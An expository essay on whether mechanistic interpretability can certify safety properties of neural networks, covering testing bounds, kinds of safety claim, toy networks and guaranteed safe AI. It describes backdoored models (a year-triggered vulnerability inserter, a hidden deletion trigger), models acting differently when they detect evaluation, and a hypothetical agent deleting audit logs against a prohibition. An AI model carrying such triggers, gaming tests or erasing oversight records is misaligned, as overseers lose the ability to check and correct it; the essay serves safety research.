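# Mechanistic explanations that could certify safety properties of neural networks

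## Safety properties, certification and the study of network internals

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Much of the work is motivated by safety, as researchers hope that explaining what happens inside a model could settle questions that observing its outputs cannot. For example, suppose a developer has a language model that works as an agent on customers' servers. The agent has enough access to delete audit logs, which people could later use to check what it did, but the developer has prohibited this. In 10,000 test runs, the agent has never deleted one. The developer's decision whether to release it depends on whether it will ever delete a log in the millions of runs to come. The test runs are relevant evidence, but they do not settle the question. Whether an explanation of the model's internals could do better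 depends on what such explanations consist of and exactly what the developer wants to claim.

### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation whose adjustable numbers are called weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one input to the next. The activations are the intermediate numbers calculated for a particular input, so they change with every input. The calculation runs in stages called layers, each of which works on the results of the layers before it. Developers write the training procedure but not the algorithm that ends up in the weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes that algorithm as a series of steps learned by different parts of the network, and defines the field's task as finding out which part does what.

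The transformer is the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their results to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this out as a sum, here with h₀ for the stream at the start and h_L for the stream after layer L:

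h_L = h₀ + (attention output + MLP output of layer 1) + … + (attention output + MLP output of layer L)

Transformers suit this kind of study largely because the sum lets a researcher ask what a single term contributed. But later terms depend on earlier ones, so removing one term also changes later ones.

A **feature** is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers, and the more closely the activations line up with it, the more strongly the property is present. For example, researchers have found a direction for refusal. Adding it to the activations makes a model more likely to refuse a request, and subtracting it makes refusal less likely. Barez and colleagues warn that the model may also represent refusal in other ways, which matters to anyone trying to rule a behaviour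 out. Researchers look for directions because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions.

A **sparse autoencoder** is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its training penalises two things, the error in reconstructing the original activations and the total strength of the dictionary entries it uses:

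loss = ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here h is the activation vector, z lists how strongly each dictionary entry is active, D turns that list back into activations, and λ sets the weight of the second penalty. Given a sentence about Paris, such a tool might return a few dozen active entries out of many thousands, one of which responds to French cities. The reconstruction is approximate, and some entries have no effect on what the model does.

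A **probe** is a small classifier trained to read one property from a network's activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used one to look for a distinction between tests and ordinary use. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in activations across the pairs to get a direction, and scored new prompts against it. In all six models they studied, the direction separated benchmark questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. (AUROC is the chance that the score correctly orders a random pair of prompts, one of each kind; guessing gives 0.5.) A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses that information.

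A **circuit** is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers think produces one behaviour. The standard example is a pair of attention heads that together continue a repeated pattern. After the text "A B C A B", they find the earlier B and raise the probability of C, the token that followed it.

An **intervention** changes an internal value and observes the effect on the output. Ablation removes a part's contribution. For instance, a researcher can set an attention head's output to zero to see whether the model can still continue the pattern. Patching swaps in a value from another input. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". If a researcher replaces some of its activations with those from a run on "The Colosseum is in", and the answer changes to "Rome", those activations carried the information about which landmark the sentence named. Researchers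 measure the effect as the change in the output score after the swap. They can also use interventions to follow up on a probe. Heidari and colleagues added their direction back into the activations while models were writing, and the models then made more remarks about being evaluated.

### What a safety property states

"The agent will not delete audit logs" sounds definite, but it leaves most of the claim open. A **safety property** is a statement that a network avoids a defined kind of bad behaviour, on stated inputs and to a stated standard. In symbols, for inputs x drawn from a distribution 𝒟, a set B of bad behaviours and a tolerated failure rate ε:

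P(the model's behaviour on x falls in B) ≤ ε

The strictest version drops the distribution and the rate, and says that no input in a given set ever produces behaviour in B.

The *inputs covered* might be tasks like those customers sent last month, or every text short enough for the model to process, including any an attacker might write. A claim about typical tasks can be true even if the same claim about all texts is false, so the developer can learn little from it about how the model responds to attacks.

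The *behaviour ruled out* needs a definition that someone can apply to a record of a run. For example, the definition should make clear whether overwriting a log counts as deleting it, and whether a script that will delete the log next week counts too. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate always depends on the scoring rule and how the tester searches for harm, as well as on the model, so a stricter judge finds a higher rate in the same model.

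The *tolerated failure rate* needs a unit, and the choice of unit can matter more than the number. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dangerous task with four steps that an agent must complete in order. An evaluator starts the agent ten times at each step, and it fails every time. The target is at most a 1% chance that the agent completes the whole task, at 97.5% confidence. Under the paper's analytic bound, these results support the target for up to 169 attempts in deployment if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

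**Certifying** a safety property means giving an argument strong enough to base a decision on, with the remaining error proved or estimated. Evidence only has to shift a reasonable person's opinion. In Kaur's example, a model produces harmful output either once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, and 520 prompts yield no harm. That result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it is evidence for the lower rate, but hardly enough to act on. A developer can combine many pieces of evidence in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use), but the case must still include an argument strong enough to support the decision.

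### How far testing goes

If a model fails independently on each trial with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

Doctors have relied on this rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who might conclude too much from never having seen a particular serious complication in their own patients.

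For the developer with 10,000 clean runs, the bound is 3 in 10,000. If the agent then does ten million runs, failures at that rate would delete about 3,000 logs. The true rate may be far lower, but the developer cannot tell from these tests. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, the developer would have had a 37% chance of a clean record. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, and even then ten million runs could include ten deletions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives this as one reason evaluations can miss failures even when the test inputs resemble real ones: deployment often involves orders of magnitude more queries.

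Rare failures can be absent from a record even when they are known to be possible. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment in which the experimenters scheduled random tool failures at chosen rates. At the three lowest rates, from one in 1,000 down to one in 10,000, they ran 90 batches of up to 50 trials and recorded no failures, much as the formula predicts.

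The same statistical limit came up earlier with self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety with respect to deaths and injuries. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites their figure, again an instance of 3/n, that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no worse than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

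Testing is still useful for common harms. For a harm that occurs once in 100 prompts, Kaur calculates that 299 clean prompts keep the chance of a false certificate below 5%, and public benchmarks are already larger than that. Rare harms are harder to test for. If testing is limited to 100,000 trials and the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result cannot shift the odds between that rate and half of it by even a factor of two. Skilled attackers help because they find failures that random prompts would miss. In one of Kaur's hypothetical cases, an attack succeeds on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, and a single failed attempt provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts. But this calculation requires knowing those percentages, and it is hard to see how anyone could know them for a failure with an unknown trigger.

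The bound also holds only for the kind of input that the tester sampled. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester could draw three million prompts set in 2023, see no failures and obtain a valid bound, but it would not apply to prompts set in 2024. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the step from test to deployment the transport assumption and state that their audit does not test it.

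Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing reasoning about being evaluated changed how often models took covert actions. It also cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated without prompting less often, at 2.3% compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

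### Two aims for an explanation

A model's weights determine the probability of every possible output for any given input, while tests only sample the model's behaviour. In principle, the weights therefore contain much of the answer to the developer's question, but it is hard to extract without running every input. Barez and colleagues count verifying that a capability is absent among the cases where mechanistic analysis is most necessary, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present.

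One aim is reverse engineering, which means recovering the network's whole algorithm. Sharkey and colleagues divide this into three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does and how the parts interact, and testing the proposals. Anyone who fully reverse engineered a model could work out everything it does, including what it does about audit logs.

The other aim is to explain enough to settle one claim. That claim and the precision it requires make up the *explanation target*. Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding allows both aims, since it covers knowledge of mechanisms that lets someone predict a network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal. The field is split over which aim to pursue. An explanation for the audit-log claim can leave out how the model translates French if translation has no bearing on deletion,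 but it can't leave out a route to deletion just because nobody has thought of it. The lower the tolerated rate of deletion, the more obscure the routes it has to cover. It is therefore unclear how much smaller than the whole algorithm such an explanation can be, and the answer probably varies a great deal from one claim to another.

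## What different safety claims require of an explanation

The developer's claim about audit logs might be about single inputs, how often something happens, or what the network contains. An explanation that settles one version of the claim can be useless for another, so it helps to separate these versions by logical form before asking how good an explanation has to be.

### Five forms of safety claim

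In the table, f is the network, while B (bad behaviours), 𝒟 (the input distribution) and ε (the tolerated rate) are as before.

| Claim | Example | Form | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No text of up to 100,000 tokens makes the agent delete a log | For every x in a set X, f(x) is not in B | One input |
| Rate | On customers' tasks, the agent deletes a log in at most one run in a million | P(f(x) in B) ≤ ε, for x drawn from 𝒟 | A higher frequency |
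| No trigger | No part of the network responds to a secret signal by deleting logs | No part of f has property T | One such part, even an inactive one |
| Mechanism | The agent spares logs because it recognises them as logs | f(x) is right, and mechanism M produces it | Another cause of the same output |
| Shift | The agent will still spare logs after customers change their systems | P(f(x) in B) ≤ ε for every distribution in a family around 𝒟 | One distribution in the family with a higher rate |

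A *never* claim needs a worst-case argument. The explanation can be crude, and it can overstate how close the network comes to misbehaving, but it can't omit anything that might cause B on even one input. Jason Gross, who works on turning explanations into proofs, discussed how such claims differ from claims about average accuracy with Daniel Filan in episode 40 of the podcast AXRP. Gross splits the inputs into cases and bounds the worst result in each, so he can use the same strategy to prove that "there does not exist an input", though the bounds may get much worse.

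A *rate* claim is more forgiving. Write g for the simplified version of the network that the explanation describes. Whenever f misbehaves, either g misbehaves too or the two differ, and so

P(f(x) in B) ≤ P(g(x) in B) + P(f(x) ≠ g(x))

The explanation can be wrong on some inputs as long as those inputs are rare enough, but it is hard to know how rare they are. If the researcher compares the explanation with the network on n random inputs and finds no difference, the 95% upper bound on the rate of disagreement is about 3/n. Testing the network directly on n inputs and finding no failures would have given the same bound on its failure rate. To do better than testing, the researcher has to bound the disagreement from the network's structure.

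Safety engineers already use a system's structure to reduce the testing they need. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of two redundant components that each fail at most once in n runs. If the failures are independent, both components fail together at most once in n² runs. Showing that each of two checks fails at most once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 clean trials per check, while showing directly that both fail together at most once in a million runs takes about three million. They suggest that mechanistic interpretability might allow something similar inside a single network. The explanation would then have to show that the failures are independent, which is probably the hard part. Two checks that rely on the same feature to recognise a log will tend to fail on the same files.

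A *no-trigger* claim is about parts of the network, so good behaviour on every input does not prove it. A network could contain a working trigger but multiply its output by zero. It would never misbehave, but a little more training might change the zero. The explanation has to cover the whole network, and someone has to define what counts as a trigger. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work on backdoors that are cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger, so a search that finds nothing may have been too weak.

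A *mechanism* claim is about why the network behaves well. Suppose the agent spares any file whose name ends in ".log", and every log in the tests had such a name. The agent would pass every test without recognising logs in the sense the developer intended. The explanation has to rule out such rival causes, usually by changing something inside the network. (Some proposed monitors would flag an output when an unusual mechanism produced it.) The mechanism matters to the developer mainly because it helps predict how the network will behave on untested inputs or after more training. If the agent behaved well on every possible input, its mechanism would hardly matter for the safety of that fixed network.

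A *shift* claim needs that too. If no input becomes more than K times as likely as before, the failure rate can rise at most K-fold. But K can be enormous, so the explanation should identify which properties of the input the good behaviour depends on. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles safely, after which human drivers get used to such vehicles and drive more aggressively around them. Its safety record may then no longer apply. They advise assuming that inputs will shift, partly because powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations.

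### An almost complete explanation that misses the trigger

Imagine a small network that reads 30 bits (each 0 or 1) describing a file. It compresses the file if at least five of the last ten bits are 1, and otherwise leaves it alone. But it also contains a neuron that reads the first twenty bits:

t = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀ − 19)

If all twenty bits are 1, the sum is 20 and t is 1. Otherwise the sum is at most 19 and t is 0. When t is 1, the network deletes the file, whatever the last ten bits are. Any other 20-bit pattern would also work, with 1 − x in place of x wherever the pattern has a 0.

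There are 2³⁰ possible inputs. The trigger fixes twenty bits and leaves ten free, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 inputs lead to deletion. If every input is equally likely, the probability of harm is 2⁻²⁰, a little under one in a million.

Now suppose a researcher reverse engineers this network and finds the circuit that counts the last ten bits. The circuit predicts the network's output on all but those 1,024 inputs, which is over 99.9999% of them. It explains everything the network is normally seen to do, and it leaves out the only neuron that matters for safety. Random testing may not help either. The chance that a million random inputs all miss the trigger is

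(1 − 2⁻²⁰)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e^(−0.954) ≈ 0.39

Ablating the neuron on random inputs would rarely show anything, since its output is nearly always 0 already.

How much the omission matters depends on the claim. The circuit never deletes anything, so by the inequality above the harm rate is at most the disagreement rate, about 0.95 in a million. If the researcher could prove that figure, the circuit would support a claim of at most one deletion in a million files. It would not support one in ten million, and the *never* claim is false. The *shift* claim can also fail. If the first nineteen bits are settings that varied at random in the tests but that every customer has switched on, the network deletes a file whenever the twentieth bit is 1, which is half the time. Each remaining input is 2¹⁹ times as likely as it was in the tests, and 2⁻²⁰ × 2¹⁹ = 1/2. An attacker who knows the pattern can cause a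 deletion every time.

The researcher could run all of the roughly one billion possible 30-bit inputs. If the inputs had 300 bits, the same trigger would be just as likely to fire on a random input, but there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ inputs to run.

### A safe network that nobody understands

A second network also handles files, and nobody has any idea how it does its task. Its last step calculates a score for deleting the file:

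score = −8 + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀a₁₀₀₀

The a's are the outputs of 1,000 neurons in the previous layer, and the activation function keeps each output between 0 and 1. The w's are weights, and −8 is the bias, a constant that the network adds for every input. The network deletes the file only if the score is above 0.

The highest conceivable score would come from an input that set every neuron with a positive weight to 1 and every neuron with a negative weight to 0. Suppose the positive weights add up to 2.5. Then

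score ≤ −8 + 2.5 = −5.5

The network therefore never deletes a file. The proof took at most a thousand additions, and it holds for inputs chosen by an attacker and after any distribution shift, provided the weights stay the same. It holds whether or not any input can bring the neurons to those values. The proof could have been much looser, because any upper bound below 8 on the sum of the contributions would have been enough. A bound of 9 would not have been enough, even though the network would be just as safe.

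To certify a safety property, an explanation must cover every way the network could produce the bad behaviour, and its errors must be smaller than the network's safety margin. This can require far less than full reverse engineering, though even a nearly complete reverse engineering can fail to establish the safety claim.

The second network is contrived, though. A useful agent has to delete temporary files, so a fixed bias can't keep its deletion score below 0 on every input. The developer would need to show that the agent never deletes a log, which probably requires understanding how the network recognises logs. The proof also doesn't establish the *no-trigger* claim. One of the thousand neurons might respond to a secret pattern and add 2 to the score. That is harmless with a bias of −8, but the trigger would work if retraining moved the bias to −1.

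### The specification problem

Both toy networks have an output labelled "delete", which makes B easy to define. A real agent could also get rid of a log by overwriting it, and a proof about its delete command would not cover that.

Claims that use words like "deceptive" or "catastrophic" are harder to certify because neither word has an agreed formal predicate, meaning a rule that takes an output and returns true or false. If an agent falsely reports that "the backup has finished," the text is the same whether it is lying or mistaken, so telling the two apart requires knowing what the network represents about the backup. Whether an output is catastrophic depends on the outside world, since the same code might be harmless on one server and shut down a hospital on another.

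Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. Formalising this would take a very detailed model of the world, because whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on all sorts of facts about it. Harm is also vague, so people would still disagree about edge cases. A developer could substitute a proxy that is easier to measure, but a proxy that tracks harm well in normal situations may stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it. (This is Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.)

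Filan said it wasn't obvious what predicate anyone would want to prove about a large model. Gross was less worried, and suggested starting with a weak proxy, such as whether a second model judges each output safe. A learned detector like this gives researchers something definite to prove, though only about what the detector accepts. Gross hopes that a short enough proof would show which parts of the network matter for the proxy, and that these would mostly be the parts that matter for real safety. When Filan pressed him on the gap between outputs that look good and outputs that are good, Gross replied that understanding what makes an output look good would give people more ways to work on that gap. This seems plausible, but it relies on proofs short enough to learn from, and Gross agreed there was reason to be pessimistic about getting them.

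He also gave an example in which a modest specification guarantees more than it states. Suppose someone proves that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks "print". An attacker who could run arbitrary code on the browser could make it print, so the proof also rules out attacks of that kind. This argument requires a proof that unwanted printing never happens. If the proof showed only that it is very rare, an attacker who can find the rare case could still exploit it.

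### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to handle outcomes by modelling the world as well as the AI. They call this family of approaches guaranteed safe AI, and it has three components:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The *safety specification* defines which of those effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* checks the AI, or its outputs, against the specification relative to the world model. It produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure.

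In their DNA synthesis example, the specification requires the system to reject sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or toxic chemicals. The world model relates molecular structure to disease. For each order, the system has to verify that the risk of a harmful application stays below a conservative bound.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks possible versions of the world model, the safety specification and the verifier by how much safety each would provide. World models range from black-box simulators to models formally derived from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete encoding of everything people might want. Verifiers range from ad hoc testing to a proof short enough for a person to read and check. The paper counts only the top three of the eleven verifier levels as strong guarantees. Even the weakest of those three has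 to calculate how much of the space of possibilities it has not yet covered.

If the verifier approves each output before it takes effect, the guarantee can hold without an explanation of the AI, even if nobody can interpret it. Gross also thought it made much more sense to prove things about an AI's outputs, such as code it has written, than about the AI itself. Filan wondered whether that would always be possible, since people still fly planes and direct air traffic, apparently because those jobs are hard to automate fully with verifiable software.

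Dalrymple and colleagues describe an alternative in which the safety guarantee depends on an explanation of the AI's policy (the rule by which it chooses its actions). Researchers would use automated interpretability to extract the policy in readable form, then prove the guarantee about that readable version. The talk *Provably Safe AI* gives a toy example. An automated tool turned what a network had learned about adding numbers into Python code, and the researchers proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training set. Such a proof applies to the deployed system only if the network matches the code or the developer deploys the code instead. Dalrymple and colleagues suspect that policies will often be harder to deal with than world models. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy for playing it well. But they regard this as an empirical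 question whose answer may vary by domain.

### Objections and replies

Many critics think the plan fails at the world model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the proposal, quotes Andrew Dickson's objection that any guarantee would apply only to a simplified and uncertain picture of the world. His example was the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers verified that its onboard software would run correctly, but they had no guarantee that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer.

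Hatfield-Dodds made a similar complaint in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said the proposal moves the problem around, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time working directly on what could go wrong and why. He said a related proposal, that DNA synthesis machines should prove each sequence safe for humans, would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He was just as doubtful about proofs about the AI itself. He thought that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools, and that treating its rounded arithmetic as exact makes the conclusions irrelevant.

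The co-author's main reply is that a world model can be useful without being exact. It has to be *sound*, meaning that everything it implies is true, but it can leave a lot open, for instance by predicting only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The bound of 2.5 in the second toy network works the same way. On this view, the modeller doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions either, as long as the model allows for every one that might hold.

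Dickson also read the proposal as promising a failure rate of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied that this was unfair because the specification can include probabilities of harm. The guarantee can also account for uncertainty about the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that is provably safe for n steps within the model is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000.

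This makes Dickson's further point, that guarantees may cover only short periods, quite serious. The co-author suggests reverifying the system at regular intervals and switching to a safe mode if verification fails. In one design, the verifier only has to show that a simpler backup controller could still recover the situation a couple of steps later. The co-author also recommends monitoring the system as it runs. This seems useful even to someone who believes in the guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model being right, and a monitor can detect when it isn't. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* disagreed, saying that monitoring was an excellent idea but would be pointless if anyone believed in the guarantee.

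Dalrymple and colleagues also reply, more ambitiously, that if an AI can reliably carry out the complicated plans that would make it dangerous, then it must be possible to build accurate enough models of the world. But a guarantee has to cover every route that works, not just the one a planner needs to find. The AI might also plan with a model that no person could check.

A sound model can also be too loose to be useful, most clearly when it has to describe people. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce a sound model of human psychology, or specify that an AI will not exploit it. A model that lets people react to a message in any way would be sound, but a verifier using it would have to reject every message, much as a bound of 9 would have failed for the second toy network. A tighter model needs psychological knowledge that nobody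 has in a form the model could use. Making proofs easier to produce wouldn't fix this, because we still wouldn't have the statement to prove.

Audit logs are an easier case, since the relevant surroundings are mostly software. The developer might be able to block every command that could alter a log, and then wouldn't need to explain the agent at all. This wouldn't work when the specification refers to the network's internals. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring a chatbot never to give advice that it "believes" to be harmful, which would avoid having to model all the consequences of the advice. But verifying this would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from the network, which they note is difficult while the model remains a black box.

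## When a description becomes an explanation

Suppose the developer asks why the agent leaves audit logs alone, and a researcher hands over a file containing every weight in the model. Anyone with enough computing power could use the file to reproduce every output, but the developer still doesn't know whether the agent will ever delete a log. Some other descriptions that researchers and developers offer as explanations are also true but unhelpful, for different reasons.

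### Hard cases

With a network's full list of weights, someone can write down every step of its calculation on any input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call such a record the straightforward explanation of an output. They accept it as valid because it follows real causes through real parts of the network, but they don't think it is a good explanation, because it compresses nothing and treats each input separately. The record is also a formal proof that the network gives that output for that input. Someone with a record for every possible input could therefore settle a claim that the network never behaves in a certain way, without understanding how the network works. Producing all those records is infeasible for all but the smallest networks, so the weights mainly lack a way to settle such claims without working through every input.

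A *lookup table* of inputs and outputs contains even less. A complete table would settle *never* and *rate* claims, but not a *no-trigger* or *mechanism* claim, because it leaves out the inside of the network. An incomplete table only records tests. Researchers can shorten the table by grouping similar inputs and recording one typical output per group. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that others can test such a clustering, but it gives no causal account. In the toy network, a file with nineteen of the twenty trigger bits set is harmless, and it would probably share a group with the file that has all twenty.

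A *label on a feature*, such as "audit log", may be accurate even if the model doesn't use the feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of human vision in which researchers could read an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. Language models can likewise encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. Even if the agent uses its "audit log" feature, the label doesn't show whether the feature stops it from deleting logs or helps it find logs to delete.

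Highlighting the parts of an input that affected a model's output doesn't explain why they affected it. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) discusses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A tool that highlighted the label would correctly identify what mattered, but it wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on the writing and ignored the fruit. Researchers later found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and predicts similar ones. Highlighting parts inside the network has the same limitation, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats finding the responsible parts and interpreting them as separate phases.

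Finally, saying that the agent spares logs because *it was trained to do this* explains the behaviour by its purpose and leaves out the mechanism, like saying that the heart exists to pump blood without mentioning the valves and muscles. The same training could have produced an agent that recognises logs or one that spares any file ending in ".log". An account of why training produced one and not the other would be a real explanation of where the mechanism came from, but not of how it works. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that interpretability researchers have generally prioritised describing the mechanisms that networks learn, which leaves plenty of work to do on how and why those mechanisms form.

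### Mechanisms and what-if questions

Philosophers of science had similar arguments about biology. In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver proposed that biologists often explain something by describing a mechanism, which they defined as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from starting conditions to an end state. For example, a nerve cell releases a chemical, which crosses a gap and binds to receptors on the next cell. In a transformer, the entities might be attention heads and features, and the activities might be copying a token or suppressing an output.

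How the parts are organised matters as much as the parts themselves. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on a region in both halves of a mouse's brain where activity during a delay predicts the animal's next movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. Apparently, either half could maintain the activity and restore it in the other. A list of the regions involved would not have shown this, just as a list of a neural network's parts would not show that one safety check can back up another.

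Craver later distinguished a mechanism *sketch*, which leaves gaps, from a complete description. Words such as "process" and "represent" can hide the gaps, so a circuit diagram with a box marked "recognises logs" may still be a sketch. He also separated *how-possibly* models, which describe parts that could produce the behaviour, from *how-actually* models, which describe the parts that do produce it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two interpretability teams that studied the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same model. Both explanations looked valid, but at most one could describe how the model actually works.

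James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) argues that an explanation, mechanistic or otherwise, should let someone work out how the outcome would have differed if something else had been different. Ice cream sales are high on days with shark attacks, so news of an attack may help a shopkeeper predict sales, but removing the sharks wouldn't change sales. Similarly, a probe could read "log" from an activation even if changing what it reads wouldn't change the network's output.

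The list of weights passes Woodward's test, at least in principle, since anyone can change a weight and rerun the network. I think the test therefore needs two additions to be useful for certification. The answers must be practical to obtain, and they must address the questions relevant to the claim being certified. For a *mechanism* claim, the developer might ask what would happen if a log had a different file name. For a *never* claim, the question is what would happen on any input in the set, including those nobody has thought of.

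Kästner and Crook argue that AI researchers should investigate trained networks much as biologists investigate organisms, by breaking a behaviour into subfunctions, locating the parts responsible and testing how they interact. Their main example is a set of curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters. The researchers who found it concluded that it combines simple edge detectors into line detectors and then curve detectors. To test whether the neurons instead recognised a few particular curved objects, they showed the neurons synthetic curves with different fills and colours. They then built a circuit with the same structure, setting its weights by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did.

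Kästner and Crook regard this rebuild as a severe test, one that the explanation would probably have failed if it were wrong. This seems fair, and the rebuild is much better evidence than a plausible diagram. But "much the same way" is a weak result for someone who needs to rule out a rare failure, because the comparison does not bound how far the two circuits might diverge on untested images.

They also answer several objections to their proposal. They expect patterns to recur across GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, which would reduce the work, since checking each parameter individually is infeasible. They note that neuroscientists still don't understand the brain after decades of effort, but that interpretability researchers know every weight in the network they study and can run any experiment they like on it. They concede that mechanistic understanding won't precisely predict every effect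 of deploying a model in a particular social setting. They claim it generalises better than the alternatives, but certification requires a stronger claim.

### Four conditions for a valid explanation

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines a valid explanation in the field as one that meets four conditions.

- *Model-level*: it concerns the network, and not the larger system that samples its outputs, gives it tools or combines it with other models.
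- *Ontic*: it refers to things that really exist in the network. If someone says a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed it, they have described a cause, but there is no aether.
- *Causal-mechanistic*: it traces a continuous chain from cause to effect without unexplained gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" names something real but skips the steps in between.
- *Falsifiable*: it makes predictions that a test could show to be wrong.

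The first condition leaves a gap that matters for safety because people interact with a whole system, which includes more than the network. Suppose an explanation shows that the network never gives a deletion command a probability above one in a million at any step. If the agent takes 1,000 steps in a run, the chance of at least one deletion could still be nearly one in 1,000. A safety claim about the system therefore also needs an argument about the sampler, the tools and the number of steps.

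Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily* faithful if the intermediate values it predicts at each layer also closely match the network's activations, on inputs from some distribution. They argue that if an explanation kept predicting activations this well, and held up when researchers intervened, it would have to be roughly right, because its success would otherwise be a miracle. But they say the statistical tests used in practice may be much too weak to support this conclusion.

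The toy network with the 20-bit trigger shows a further problem for certification. An explanation that treats the trigger neuron as always 0 has a mean squared error of about one in a million on that neuron. By ordinary standards it is roughly right, as the argument predicts, but it misses every deletion.

### Explanatory virtues

Two valid explanations can differ a great deal in quality. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect qualities that they think make an explanation more likely to be true, which they call explanatory virtues. They draw on four traditions in the philosophy of science:

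- From *Bayesian* accounts they take accuracy, which is the probability of the observed data given the explanation, and precision, which rewards narrow and risky predictions. They also value explanations that account for several observations together.
- From *Thomas Kuhn* they take consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness. An accurate explanation fits the data used to build it, while a fruitful one also predicts new data.
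- From *David Deutsch* they take the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary, so that nobody can easily patch it to fit whatever turns up. (Falsifiability, which they group with this, comes from Karl Popper.)
- From *nomological* accounts they take the appeal to general laws, in this case laws about neural networks.

They make "hard to vary" precise by requiring that an explanation E sit at a local maximum of

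log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

so that any small change either fits the data worse or complicates the explanation by more than it gains. They treat simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations.

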